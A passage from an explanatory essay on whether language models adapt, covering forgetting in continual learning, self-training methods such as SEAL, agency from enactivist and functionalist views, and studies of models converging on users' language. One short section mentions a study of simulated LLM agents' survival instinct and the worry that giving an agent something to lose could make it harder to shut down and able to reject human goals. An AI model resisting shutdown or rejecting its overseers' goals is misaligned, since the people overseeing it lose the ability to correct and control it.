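A network with two weights shows how this happens. It predicts w₁ × a + w₂ × b, and its weights are 1 and 0. In an old case, a = 1 and b = 0, and the network gives the right answer, 1. In a new case, a = 1 and b = 1, and the right answer is 3, but the network again predicts 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error, which is 2, and to that weight's input, which is 1 for both. With a step size of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and the weights become 2 and 1. The network now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old case has gone from 1 to 2.

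The network could have fit both cases exactly, with weights of 1 and 2. The step caused damage because it used only the new case. Alternating between the two cases would lead to the right weights, which is why developers usually mix their training data thoroughly. Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the neuroscientist's version of this idea, in which the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and the cortex then learns it slowly, in between other experiences.

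A deployed model has no such mixture; it meets one situation after another. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent gets only one attempt at each, because nobody can reset the world. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Khurram Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example harms all its previous knowledge. He was speaking alongside Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and his co-founder in a company founded to build agents that keep learning.

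Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His remedy begins by giving every weight its own step size. In the example above, a step size of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second would lead straight to the weights 1 and 2. It's hard to know which weights to protect, so the network would have to learn its step sizes as well. Javed therefore thinks developers would need to train a new model from scratch this way rather than add the method to an existing one.

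Networks can also lose their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Sutton attributes this to training gradually using up the variety provided by a network's random starting weights. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which are useful.

Both problems can be partly remedied. Lampinen cites evidence that when a network fails at an old task, its earlier layers often still hold the relevant information, so retraining the output layers can recover the skill fairly easily. Common training techniques reduce the loss of plasticity.

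Even a model that forgot nothing would cause problems for a business. Providers save money by running many users' requests through one set of weights, which they couldn't do if each user had private weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that a company would need ways to protect privacy, deal with people who deliberately feed the model bad data, and undo bad updates.

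### Models that help to train themselves

Test-time training, described in the previous section, changes a model's weights for a single problem. The training examples can include altered copies of the ones in the prompt, such as rotated grids. The change is normally discarded after the problem, so *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classes the method as a form of in-context learning, even though weights change. It would help the office manager no more than a single chat would.

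*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method intended to make lasting changes to a model. The model reads a passage and writes out what follows from it. From the manager's correction, it might write "The company's fourth quarter ends on 31 March". A program then trains the model on those sentences and tests it without the passage. An outer loop rewards the model for writing the sentences that led to the best test results, so over time it writes better training material for itself.

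The experiment used a model with 7 billion weights and short passages from a standard reading test. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly with no passage in its context, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own sentences, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
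| The passage and sentences by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own sentences, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so storing a correction takes more than adding it to the training data. Training on sentences the model wrote itself helped much more, but even the best version answered fewer than half the questions, even though Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand with the text in its context. On this evidence, keeping a fact in a note is still much more reliable than training the model on it.

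The researchers also tested SEAL on a few simplified ARC puzzles, where a model with 1 billion weights chose the settings for its own test-time training. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone. With the settings it chose, 20% of its attempts succeeded before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. With settings chosen by people, 100% succeeded, but the researchers had picked the puzzles because those settings could solve them.

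The name "self-adapting" somewhat overstates the model's role. The model writes its training material, but the researchers' program decides when to train and supplies the test questions that determine the reward. When the model trained on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. Zweiger and colleagues count forgetting among the method's unsolved problems.

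### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues trace the problem to the transformer's design. Attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing afterwards, while the MLPs, which hold much of what the model learned in training, stay fixed. They propose replacing each MLP with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so one might change every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly, and if they later overwrite it, a slower block may still have it. They call the full design Hope.

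In their most relevant experiment, they rebuilt Llama 3 models in this way, gave them material on two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, and had them translate both into English. Ordinary in-context learning had worked when the models met each language separately, but here the models that relied on it did little better than they could from pre-training alone. Each added level of memory helped, and with three extra levels the rebuilt model nearly matched the results of ordinary in-context learning on each language separately.

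This result is encouraging, but learning two languages in a row is a much smaller test than a year of office work. The largest model Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The version of Hope without attention was also worse than a transformer at finding exact details. It retrieved a long random code from 16,000 tokens of text 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the transformer. The researchers say they have not solved forgetting in general, which they see as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size must lose some information to store more.

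Lampinen describes context distillation, a way to transfer what is in a note into a model's weights. It trains the model to give the same predictions without a piece of context as it gives with it. If this worked for the manager's note, the system could then delete the note. But nobody can do this for every context of every user, and Lampinen doubts that any current method fully solves the problem.

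### Sutton, Karpathy and Lampinen

Sutton denies that language models learn from experience, and he objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual. When an interviewer at Sequoia Capital suggested that chatbots learn through their memories of a user, he replied, "Their weights never change." He bases this view on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds. Whatever a system knows can therefore only be a rough approximation, and the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. No amount of training text or simulation can replace this adjustment, because someone would have to know in advance what to include.

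No developer could have built the office manager's financial year into the model, but a note can supply it. Javed gives a harder example. Some people lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine a note having the same effect, since the skill consists of countless small adjustments that nobody could write down.

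Composer is a counterexample to the claim that systems trained to imitate text don't learn from experience. It began as a text predictor and then improved through its users' reactions, and Javed accepts it as an example of continual learning. He objects that pooling users' reactions is inefficient, because he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. He and Sutton have therefore shown only that most models stop learning from experience when developers release them, which reflects how companies deploy models as much as it reflects imitation.

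Karpathy agrees that models lack continual learning and says that you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it. But he disagrees that animals are the right standard. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, before it could have learned to from experience, because evolution built in the ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human documents. He calls the results "ghosts", a different kind of intelligence with a different starting point. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", since it provides both knowledge and the circuits that make in-context learning possible.

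Patel objects that evolution gives animals a way of learning more than it gives them knowledge, because DNA holds far too little information to describe a brain's connections. Karpathy concedes part of this. He thinks models rely too much on their stored knowledge, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the cognitive core. He also thinks developers should make models more like animals over time, so he and Sutton disagree more about where to begin than about what models lack.

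Lampinen thinks the field spent years on the wrong problems. Researchers studied forgetting in small networks that learned many tasks in a row, but larger networks forget less, partly because updates for different tasks interfere less in wider networks. Pre-training on broad data reduces forgetting further. Developers now train language models in several very different stages, and the models wouldn't work if each stage erased what they learned in the one before.

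This is strong evidence about training with huge, varied batches, but weaker evidence about learning from one user's corrections in the order they arrive, which is what worries Javed. SEAL's results suggest that the worry is justified, at least for small models.

Lampinen considers cumulative learning the largest remaining gap. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and it may also deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as one would expect from that training. A system could keep every correction it receives and still lack this ability. For example, the office manager's chatbot could remember her corrections about quarters, holidays and invoice dates, but be no quicker to learn her company's other practices.

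### Do frozen weights rule out adaptation?

Fixed weights don't prevent a model from responding to context or learning new tasks. Such a model can follow reversed labels, and the small networks in the previous section learned new regression tasks with no change to their weights. Dherin and colleagues proved that the context can even have the same effect as a temporary change to the weights.

A model with frozen weights can't learn anything lasting on its own, but an agent system can. If the system saves "The company's financial year starts in April" and uses the note a month later to set a budget deadline, the change has lasted and helped with something new. In test-time training, the weights change but nothing lasts. So changing the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting learning.

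Frozen weights may still limit what a system can learn. The forum post suggests that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changes to the weights could create new ones. That is a conjecture, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that recombination can achieve a lot. But a note only helps a model that can already follow it, just as a written description of how to ride a bicycle is little use to someone who can't balance.

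### Are the notes the system's own memory?

Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. The forum post likens an agent system's files to the diaries and notebooks that such people rely on. These don't restore the ability to form memories, but reading them gives people enough information to carry on.

Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark made the best-known case for counting such notes as memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, provided that it is always at hand and he trusts its contents without checking. A note that an agent system writes, loads at the start of every chat and acts on automatically meets much the same conditions. A document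 that the system happens to find in a search does not meet them, even if it contains the same sentence as the note.

If the note is a memory, it belongs to the agent system, not the model. The same weights serve millions of people, but only the office manager's system has her note. If a developer replaced the model with a newer one and left the file in place, the system would still treat the first quarter as starting in April. Otto couldn't be replaced in this way, because his notebook would make little sense as a stranger's memory.

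The comparison also fails because a person with amnesia can still gain skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had Henry Molaison, a patient with severe amnesia, practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better over several days, though he never remembered having done it before. An agent system with frozen weights, by contrast, can keep a complete record of its practice while the model that reads the record remains no more skilled than it was on the first day.

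## Must an adaptive system have something at stake for itself?

If the office manager's chatbot stops accounting for her financial year starting in April, her forecast is wrong, but nothing bad happens to the chatbot. This matters a great deal to enactivists, philosophers whose approach to the mind starts from how living things keep themselves going rather than from how they process information. They think a system acts in the full sense only if its own existence depends on what it does.

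### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims again. When the sugar around it is increasing, it tumbles less often, so it gradually moves toward more sugar. A small robot with a light sensor could use the same rule to find a lamp. Enactivists think the bacterium is an agent and the robot is not.

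Barandiaran and Almendros explain that the bacterium's metabolism builds the molecules that carry it out, as well as the membrane that separates the cell from the water around it. Because the bacterium has to keep doing this to exist, some things are good for it and others are bad. Sugar keeps the process going, while a poison that damages the membrane can end it. The bacterium regulates its exchange with its surroundings accordingly, by swimming towards sugar and absorbing it. Nobody had to decide that sugar would be good for the bacterium, whereas an engineer decided that the robot should look for lamps.

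In 2009, Barandiaran and two colleagues used this case to define an agent. They noticed that most definitions describe an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms, and asked what each part of that description requires.

| Condition | What it requires | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings | Not met |
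| Normativity | Its own need to continue makes some outcomes good or bad for it | Not met |
| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | Partly met |

Interactional asymmetry rules out cases where a system benefits from something it didn't do, such as when a nurse keeps an unconscious patient alive by feeding him.

Barandiaran and Almendros think the norms can come from a person's habits and projects as well as from metabolism, because habits and projects also form a network that sustains itself. Someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because doing so is part of who she is, even though her survival doesn't depend on it.

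### How language models measure up

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the individuality condition because people build and maintain them. It is also unclear what the individual would be. The text in the context is temporary, the weights stay the same whatever the model does, and the hardware works equally well whether it runs a language model or a payroll program.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that the underlying model retains nothing. An agent system seems a better candidate because it includes its notes, but keeping notes is still a long way from maintaining its own existence.

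On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model doesn't risk disintegrating if it performs badly, and that its developers choose the error measure that defines its success. They add that models don't detect their own mistakes until someone asks, though they often can then. This evidence is weaker now that reasoning models often correct themselves partway through a problem. The main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, however, because a system can find mistakes without having anything at stake, as a spellchecker does.

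It is less clear whether language models have interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But they concede that a model whose output returns as input can change the landscape it rolls through. In an agent system, for example, a plan the model writes at the first step can guide the twentieth. This concession matters more now that agent systems work for hours at a time. After that long, most of the context may be the system's own output and the results of its actions, so the original prompt explains less of what the system does. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that such a system is a genuine agent, because it lacks individuality and normativity.

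### Jaeger on mimicry

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that nothing running on an ordinary digital computer can be an agent, even inside a robot. He too begins with how a cell makes itself. A cell builds proteins, but most work only after they fold into the right shape, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, which consists of fats and proteins the cell has built. Each part depends on the others, and the cell's basic goal is to keep this loop going. An algorithm's goal always comes from someone else, even if it is as broad as finding patterns in text.

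Jaeger accepts that a program could imitate this loop, and that simple simulated worlds have contained self-producing patterns for decades. But he doubts that such a program would be alive, because engineers deliberately separate software from hardware. A program can run on thousands of different machines without building any of them. A cell's genes encode the enzymes that read those genes, so a comparable program would have to manufacture its own processor.

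He also contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where information is scarce and problems are ill-defined, with the "small world" of algorithms, which contains only data and instructions. He concludes that algorithms can't handle ill-defined situations or create new ways of representing what they know. GPT-6 Astra's performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games counts against this conclusion. The model had to find out what counted as winning, and ARC Prize reports that it invented its own shorthand while playing. Jaeger could reply that the designers had defined every game in advance, but a player who doesn't know the goal still has to work it out.

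The argument about self-manufacture is safer because no test score could count against it, but for the same reason it doesn't predict that a model will fail any particular task.

### Language as an activity

*Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) applies the enactive view to language. Birhane and McGann argue that claims about models mastering language rest on two assumptions: that a language is a complete thing that someone could model, and that data can capture everything essential about it. They reject both because they see language as something people do together. In a job interview, for instance, two people manage pauses, tone and status as well as words, and each remark is incomplete until the other person responds to it. A transcript records little of this except the words.

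They think models lack three features of human language. Human language is embodied, so people can fall back on shared physical experience when words fail. It is participatory, because speakers keep the conversation going together. It is precarious, because a person can lose a friend or a job by saying the wrong thing. By this standard, the simplest case of language is closer to playing with a baby who can't talk yet than to producing a grammatical sentence.

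Birhane and McGann compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape as the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but a rock seen from very close turns into a blur because it has no further detail. They also claim that a model can't adjust to shared points of reference during a conversation, citing an April 2023 exchange with ChatGPT in which clarifying a question didn't improve later answers. This is wrong as a general claim, since the office manager's chatbot can work out when the third quarter ends once she has told it when the year starts. An agent system can also find details that were not in its training text by searching the web or running a program.

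Their case about human language is stronger. Much of what people do when they talk never appears in text, and the office manager's chatbot has nothing to lose if the conversation goes badly. According to *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), the user therefore has to do more of the work, finding a suitable prompt and then judging whether the answer meets the standards of the situation.

Engineers can also treat the three features as a specification. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) requires an artificial system to have all of them at once, and lists which kinds of system have which:

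| Kind of system | Embodiment | Participation in language | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents with lasting memory | No | Yes | No |
| Agents that keep internal needs in balance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Embodied agents that hold conversations | Yes | Yes | No |

Each feature therefore already exists in some artificial system, at least in an engineered form. The paper itself proposes a "mortal" agent that learns to use language through social experiences that have consequences for it. An enactivist could still object that engineers chose what the agent would need.

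### Accounts that do not require life

Functionalists define mental states by their causes, their effects on one another and the behaviour they produce. Suppose you read that it will rain, know that umbrellas keep people dry, and so take one with you. For a functionalist, drawing that inference and acting on it is what matters. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models comfortably count as agents on this kind of view. A model's inability to see the rain doesn't count against it, because a person reading the forecast can't see the rain either.

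*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar case for agent systems that record their beliefs, desires and plans in files. These records help determine what the system does, much as beliefs and desires do in everyday explanations of people's behaviour.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that an action is more than an output. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. A functionalist can explain this difference without mentioning survival, because a plan causes the reaching and only the wind causes the other movement. The example shows that agents need goals, but not that those goals must come from staying alive.

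The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates agency from intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, quotes his claim that language models can act successfully without understanding anything. Floridi uses "agent" very broadly. He and Jeff Sanders earlier defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accepted that an earthquake qualifies. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". Another objection is that the activity still involves intelligence, supplied by the user who writes the prompt and checks the answer. That objection is weaker for an agent system that works unsupervised. Barandiaran and Almendros instead speak of collective intelligence without agency, because models draw on what many people have written.

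In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) look for a standard of agency that excludes earthquakes but doesn't require an agent to be alive. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (what it can do, which may grow) and its environment. The agent's actions change all three. An agent also forms new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on other objects.

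Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this standard to Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on ChatGPT. Each character starts with a short description of itself, records what happens to it, and plans its day from that record. When one character had to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters meet the standard, though only inside the simulation. Coscientist, an agent system that designs and runs chemistry experiments, can act in a real laboratory but starts afresh after each task. They suggest that combining the two designs might produce a real artificial agent.

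A 2024 paper concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that systems that qualified could be expected soon. Agent systems that keep notes and write their own tools now seem close to meeting that standard for agency. It is harder to tell whether such a system has formed a new goal or only broken an old one into steps.

A bacterium, however, fails this standard. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but respond as their kind does, not according to what they have learned as individuals. So the enactivists' model case of an agent is not an agent on Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account. The enactivist account is about having something at stake, while theirs is about developing through experience, and a system can do either without the other.

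### Language models and active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave it, which is also how developers calculate a language model's loss on a token. If an animal expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, being warm has a surprise of 0.11 and being cold has a surprise of 2.30. A cold animal can reduce its surprise by changing its expectations or by moving into the sun.

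In practice, the theory uses a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise and is easier to calculate. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes a reward as a state that the agent aims to be in often, as the animal aims to be warm, rather than a separate signal that draws the agent towards something.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit this theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. The researchers expected that the loop might soon close, and that models might then become more aware of themselves and try to make the world match their predictions.

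Agent systems have since closed part of the loop. In ARC-AGI-3, a model sees the result of each move before choosing the next. Cursor closes a slower loop by retraining Composer on users' reactions to its edits, which changes the model's weights within hours. Neither case shows that a model wants to make the world more predictable, and active inference alone doesn't give a system anything to lose. A chatbot simply answers a surprising message, whereas a bacterium dies if it keeps encountering an unexpected lack of sugar.

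### Does adaptation require agency?

Barandiaran and Almendros present their conditions as requirements for agency, and they accept that language models can learn from a few examples. Of the four senses of "adapt", only self-maintaining adaptation requires the system to have something at stake, and that requirement is part of its definition. The other three don't require it. A model can follow reversed labels, and an agent system can use last month's correction to set a new deadline, even if failure wouldn't harm them.

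An enactivist might answer that adapting means coming to fit a situation better, which requires a standard for what counts as better. April to June is the right quarter for the chart because the office manager needs it, not because the chatbot does. This is a good point about whose purposes the change serves, but the chart has still improved, and the note will improve the next one too.

A bacterium's life depends on finding sugar, yet it learns very little. It decides when to tumble by comparing the sugar around it now with the level a few seconds ago, and it won't remember next week where the sugar was.

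Having needs may help a system adapt well. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a bacterium's self-production determines which features of its surroundings are relevant to it. A system without needs has to get its criteria for relevance from somewhere else, such as its training, and might do badly in situations where its training gave no guidance. Researchers could test this by comparing systems that have to maintain themselves with systems that don't. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a model without needs can discover an unstated goal, but only in games that someone designed to be winnable.

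### Training and evolution

Jaeger contrasts goals that come from within an organism with goals that people impose on algorithms. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil see less of a difference, arguing that every autonomous system begins with goals it didn't choose, whether they came from a programmer or from nature. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors survived by doing so, just as a model has its current weights because earlier versions of them produced smaller errors.

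The origin of a goal therefore can't be the whole difference. The effects of failure on the system seem more important. A bacterium that swims away from sugar damages the body it swims with. When a language model predicts badly during training, the training program adjusts the model's weights, but a bad answer in use leaves the model unchanged. A company may eventually withdraw a poor model, but that is more like a breeder choosing which animals to keep than like an animal finding food.

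Even living things, though, can have goals that don't serve their own survival. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, but its sting protects the hive. Jaeger accepts that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, and explains most cases by the benefit to their offspring or relatives. That explanation is sensible, but it means the bee's goal in stinging isn't to keep itself alive.

Habits are another exception. A smoker's habit keeps itself going while damaging the smoker. If habits can be a source of norms, as Barandiaran and Almendros believe, an artificial system might acquire norms of its own without a metabolism. It would need patterns of behaviour that grow stronger through its own activity and that it acts to protect. A model with fixed weights can't strengthen a habit by practising it, although an agent system that rewrites its own instructions might.

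### An agent system that has to keep itself running

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents run by language models must find energy or die. Staying still uses one unit per step, moving uses two and reproducing uses 150. The researchers told the agents about their surroundings and possible actions, but didn't tell them to survive.

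An agent's search for energy in such a world doesn't by itself show that it has a stake in surviving. Human writing is full of characters who try to stay alive, so the model could be continuing the story as such stories usually go. The energy is also only a number in the simulation. When an agent dies, the program removes it from the grid, but the model that made its decisions is unharmed and can keep controlling other agents.

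A harder case would be an agent system that has to earn money to pay for its own server. Suppose it finds customers, makes backups, repairs its software after a crash and shuts down for good if its account is empty. Losing a customer would be bad for the system itself, and the system would be the source of much of its own activity. It would nearly meet the conditions for normativity and interactional asymmetry.

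Individuality is a more difficult condition. As Barandiaran and Almendros state it, a system must produce itself or at least sustain itself. The agent system would help to sustain itself, though it would rely on power stations and chip factories. A bacterium also relies on sugar it didn't make, but it builds its own membrane and enzymes. Jaeger would reject the agent system because it doesn't build its own parts. Someone who thinks it is enough for a system to sustain itself could reasonably call the agent system an agent.

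One can also count existing systems as self-maintaining by changing what has to be maintained. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended the idea of self-production from cells to social systems, in which communication produces more communication. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, use his theory to argue that neural networks normally don't qualify, because people build them and they can't reproduce their own parts. They also cite writers who treat ChatGPT as a self-producing part of technology as a whole. But technology as a whole includes the engineers and the factories, so this does little to show that ChatGPT maintains itself.

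Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of new, digital forms of agency, and suggest that the lack of agency in current models may be a safety feature. A system that creates its own norms might adopt or reject the goals people give it. Giving an agent system something to lose would make it more like a living thing and could make it harder to shut down.

### Danger without anything at stake

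A guided missile has no interest in its own survival, yet it adjusts its course when its target turns. Even so, people may worry less about a language model when they learn it isn't an agent. Jaeger considers true artificial agency extremely unlikely, so he wants debate to focus on the dangers of existing, narrow tools. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the label "stochastic parrot" because, they warn, deflationary labels can hide real risks. They also consider it unfair to parrots, which are living agents that adapt to their surroundings.

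Some of the risks come from errors, because an agent system may build on a bad answer that a person in a chat could ignore. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of being right and one error spoils the result, a task with 50 steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that tries to bake a cake but gets eggshells and salt in the mixture and puts it in the fridge.

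Other risks arise when the system works well. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and those that can also decide what it learns and which values guide it. Barandiaran and Almendros think this could concentrate power in a new way, because rulers and employers have always depended on people who could disobey them. A model can also refuse requests, but mostly the kinds its developer has trained it to refuse.

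## When a model adjusts to a user, what is it that adjusts?

A chatbot has no stake in a conversation, but it still adjusts its language to the user. If an office manager calls her customers "members", the chatbot will probably call them that too. People do the same with one another, so conversation is where a language model's behaviour looks most like human adaptation.

### Why people start to sound alike

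Linguistic convergence is the tendency of speakers to take on each other's words, grammar and style. Someone who is asked "Did you give Sam the keys?" could answer "No, I gave Priya the keys" or "No, I gave the keys to Priya". Hearing the question makes people more likely to use the first pattern, even in a sentence about something else. They rarely notice doing it.

One explanation is automatic priming, in which hearing a construction makes it easier to retrieve for a short time, so the listener is more likely to produce it next. Another is social accommodation, in which people adjust how they speak, often unconsciously, to get on with someone or to be understood. Unlike priming, which should work much the same whoever is speaking, accommodation should depend on the relationship. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025)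 also describes a more deliberate process, in which speakers cooperate to establish common ground, for example by settling on the word "members". All three could operate in the same conversation.

### Repeated grammar

Kandra and colleagues tested whether speakers take on each other's grammar over a whole conversation. They compared the two halves of each conversation, leaving out a small piece in the middle so that they wouldn't just measure the echo of the previous sentence. For each grammatical rule a speaker used in the second half, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases ("gave Priya the keys"), they checked whether the conversation partner had used it in the first half, and whether a random speaker in a different conversation had used it. If speakers adjust to each other, the conversation partner should be more likely to have used the rule than the random speaker.

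The human data came from 650 telephone calls. For the model data, the researchers created 17 speakers by giving one model different instructions about how to talk. Each speaker then had a conversation with each of the others about what makes a good day.

| Conversations | Coefficient for "same conversation" | Increase in the odds of finding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People on the telephone | 0.228 | 26% |
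| GPT-4o with itself | 0.198 | 22% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) with itself | 0.505 or 0.364 | 66% or 44% |

The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 0.228 means the odds were e^0.228, or about 1.26, times as high. The figures for people and GPT-4o are too close to tell apart. For Llama, the paper gives 0.505 in its results table but 0.364 in its text, so it is safer to conclude only that Llama adjusted too.

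In a second test, the grammar of two of the artificial speakers grew more similar as their conversations went on. This evidence is weaker because both speakers were the same model and might have drifted back to its usual style as their starting instructions lost influence. The first test largely avoids this problem by comparing each conversation with others.

Kandra and colleagues avoid the term "priming" because it implies a human cognitive process. They suggest that something similar may be happening in models, but with a much better memory. Priming in people usually fades quickly, whereas a model keeps the exact words of the whole conversation in its context.

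### Models in place of people

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared models directly with people. They took conversations from three collections (everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews) and had a model replace one speaker from the sixth turn onwards. They could then compare the model's reply with the original speaker's reply at the same point, and with a random line from the same collection.

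The study tested 16 versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, for a total of 48 combinations of model and collection. Half the versions were only pre-trained, and half were also instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). The table shows how often the model's replies were significantly more similar to the previous turn than each alternative was.

| What they compared with the previous turn | Model closer than a random line | Model closer than the original speaker |
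|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Words in general | 85% | 79% |
| Names and other proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Function words, such as "the", "and" and "not" | 92% | 10% to 56%, depending on the type |

Models nearly always converged, and on some measures they usually converged more than people did. But a reply can resemble the previous turn without adapting to it. The largest pre-trained Llama model used quantifiers such as "some" less often than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns contained none, so leaving them out usually produced a match. For example, when a customer said, "I will take ten", the model replied, "Do you want them delivered?" This counted as more convergent than the original speaker's reply, which offered to add "some baby's breath".

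Measures of grammatical reuse have a similar problem. A reply of "Sure" can't repeat any of the grammar in a message, while a three-sentence reply will repeat some by chance. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the everyday dialogues to account for this. The instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the grammatical rules in the previous turn, compared with 14% to 17% for the pre-trained models. Each instruction-tuned model reused more than the original speakers had, but these models' replies also contained more grammatical structure. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the excess over people shrank in the four instruction-tuned Llama models, became undetectable in three of the four Gemma models, and grew somewhat in the smallest Gemma model. The pre-trained models, which had seemed close to the human level,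 now had about twice the human odds of reusing a rule, or more.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

These experiments placed models in conversations that people had already written or had models talk to themselves. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, instead used records of real conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The score measures how much more often a speaker uses a type of word right after the other speaker has used it:

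score = P(reply contains it | message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

For example, if a chatbot uses a negation in 50% of all its replies but in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one, it scores 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. ChatGPT scored about that for negation in English, while its users scored 0.08.

ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins examined. In English, its average convergence score across all types of function word was 0.068, compared with 0.035 for its users. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. The users converged with ChatGPT about as much as people did with each other in two collections of human conversations.

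The noun scores probably overstate the difference in style. If a user asks for a story about a dog, a useful reply has to mention the dog, whereas a friend can answer a remark about a dog by changing the subject. Function words depend less on the subject, and the difference was much smaller for them.

Other findings are more mixed. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found that in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, the two sides usually converged in meaning (about 77%) but often diverged in linguistic style (about 57%). In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found that GPT-4o adjusted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while its users gradually converged with it in their use of pronouns. Blevins found no consistent change over the course of a conversation, perhaps because her score measures the response to each message rather than overall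 similarity.

### Does exceeding the human level count as adaptation?

Convergence beyond the human level is good evidence that the model's output depends on its context. But context sensitivity, as defined earlier, also requires the output to fit better, and a closer match isn't always a better fit. A waiter who repeats an order word for word is being careful, but also copying the customer's accent wouldn't improve the service. Kandra, Blevins and Eberstadt measured similarity, but not whether it helped anyone.

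The excess is also a reason to doubt that models converge for the same reasons as people. Blevins and colleagues argue that people accommodate others to pursue social and communicative goals, which language models lack. They suggest that models converge because pre-training rewards them for continuing a text in the same style, and many training documents have a single author. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that pre-trained models usually converged more than instruction-tuned ones.

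Priming seems the closer match among the human explanations. In people, priming is strongest for rare constructions. Eberstadt found the same pattern in all 16 models: the previous turn increased the reuse of rare rules more than the reuse of common ones. But rare rules may also recur because they are tied to particular topics, so this doesn't prove that models have a priming mechanism. Psychologists have explained the human pattern as a kind of learning from prediction errors, but that explanation can't apply unchanged to models, whose weights stay fixed during a conversation.

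### When instructions and the user conflict

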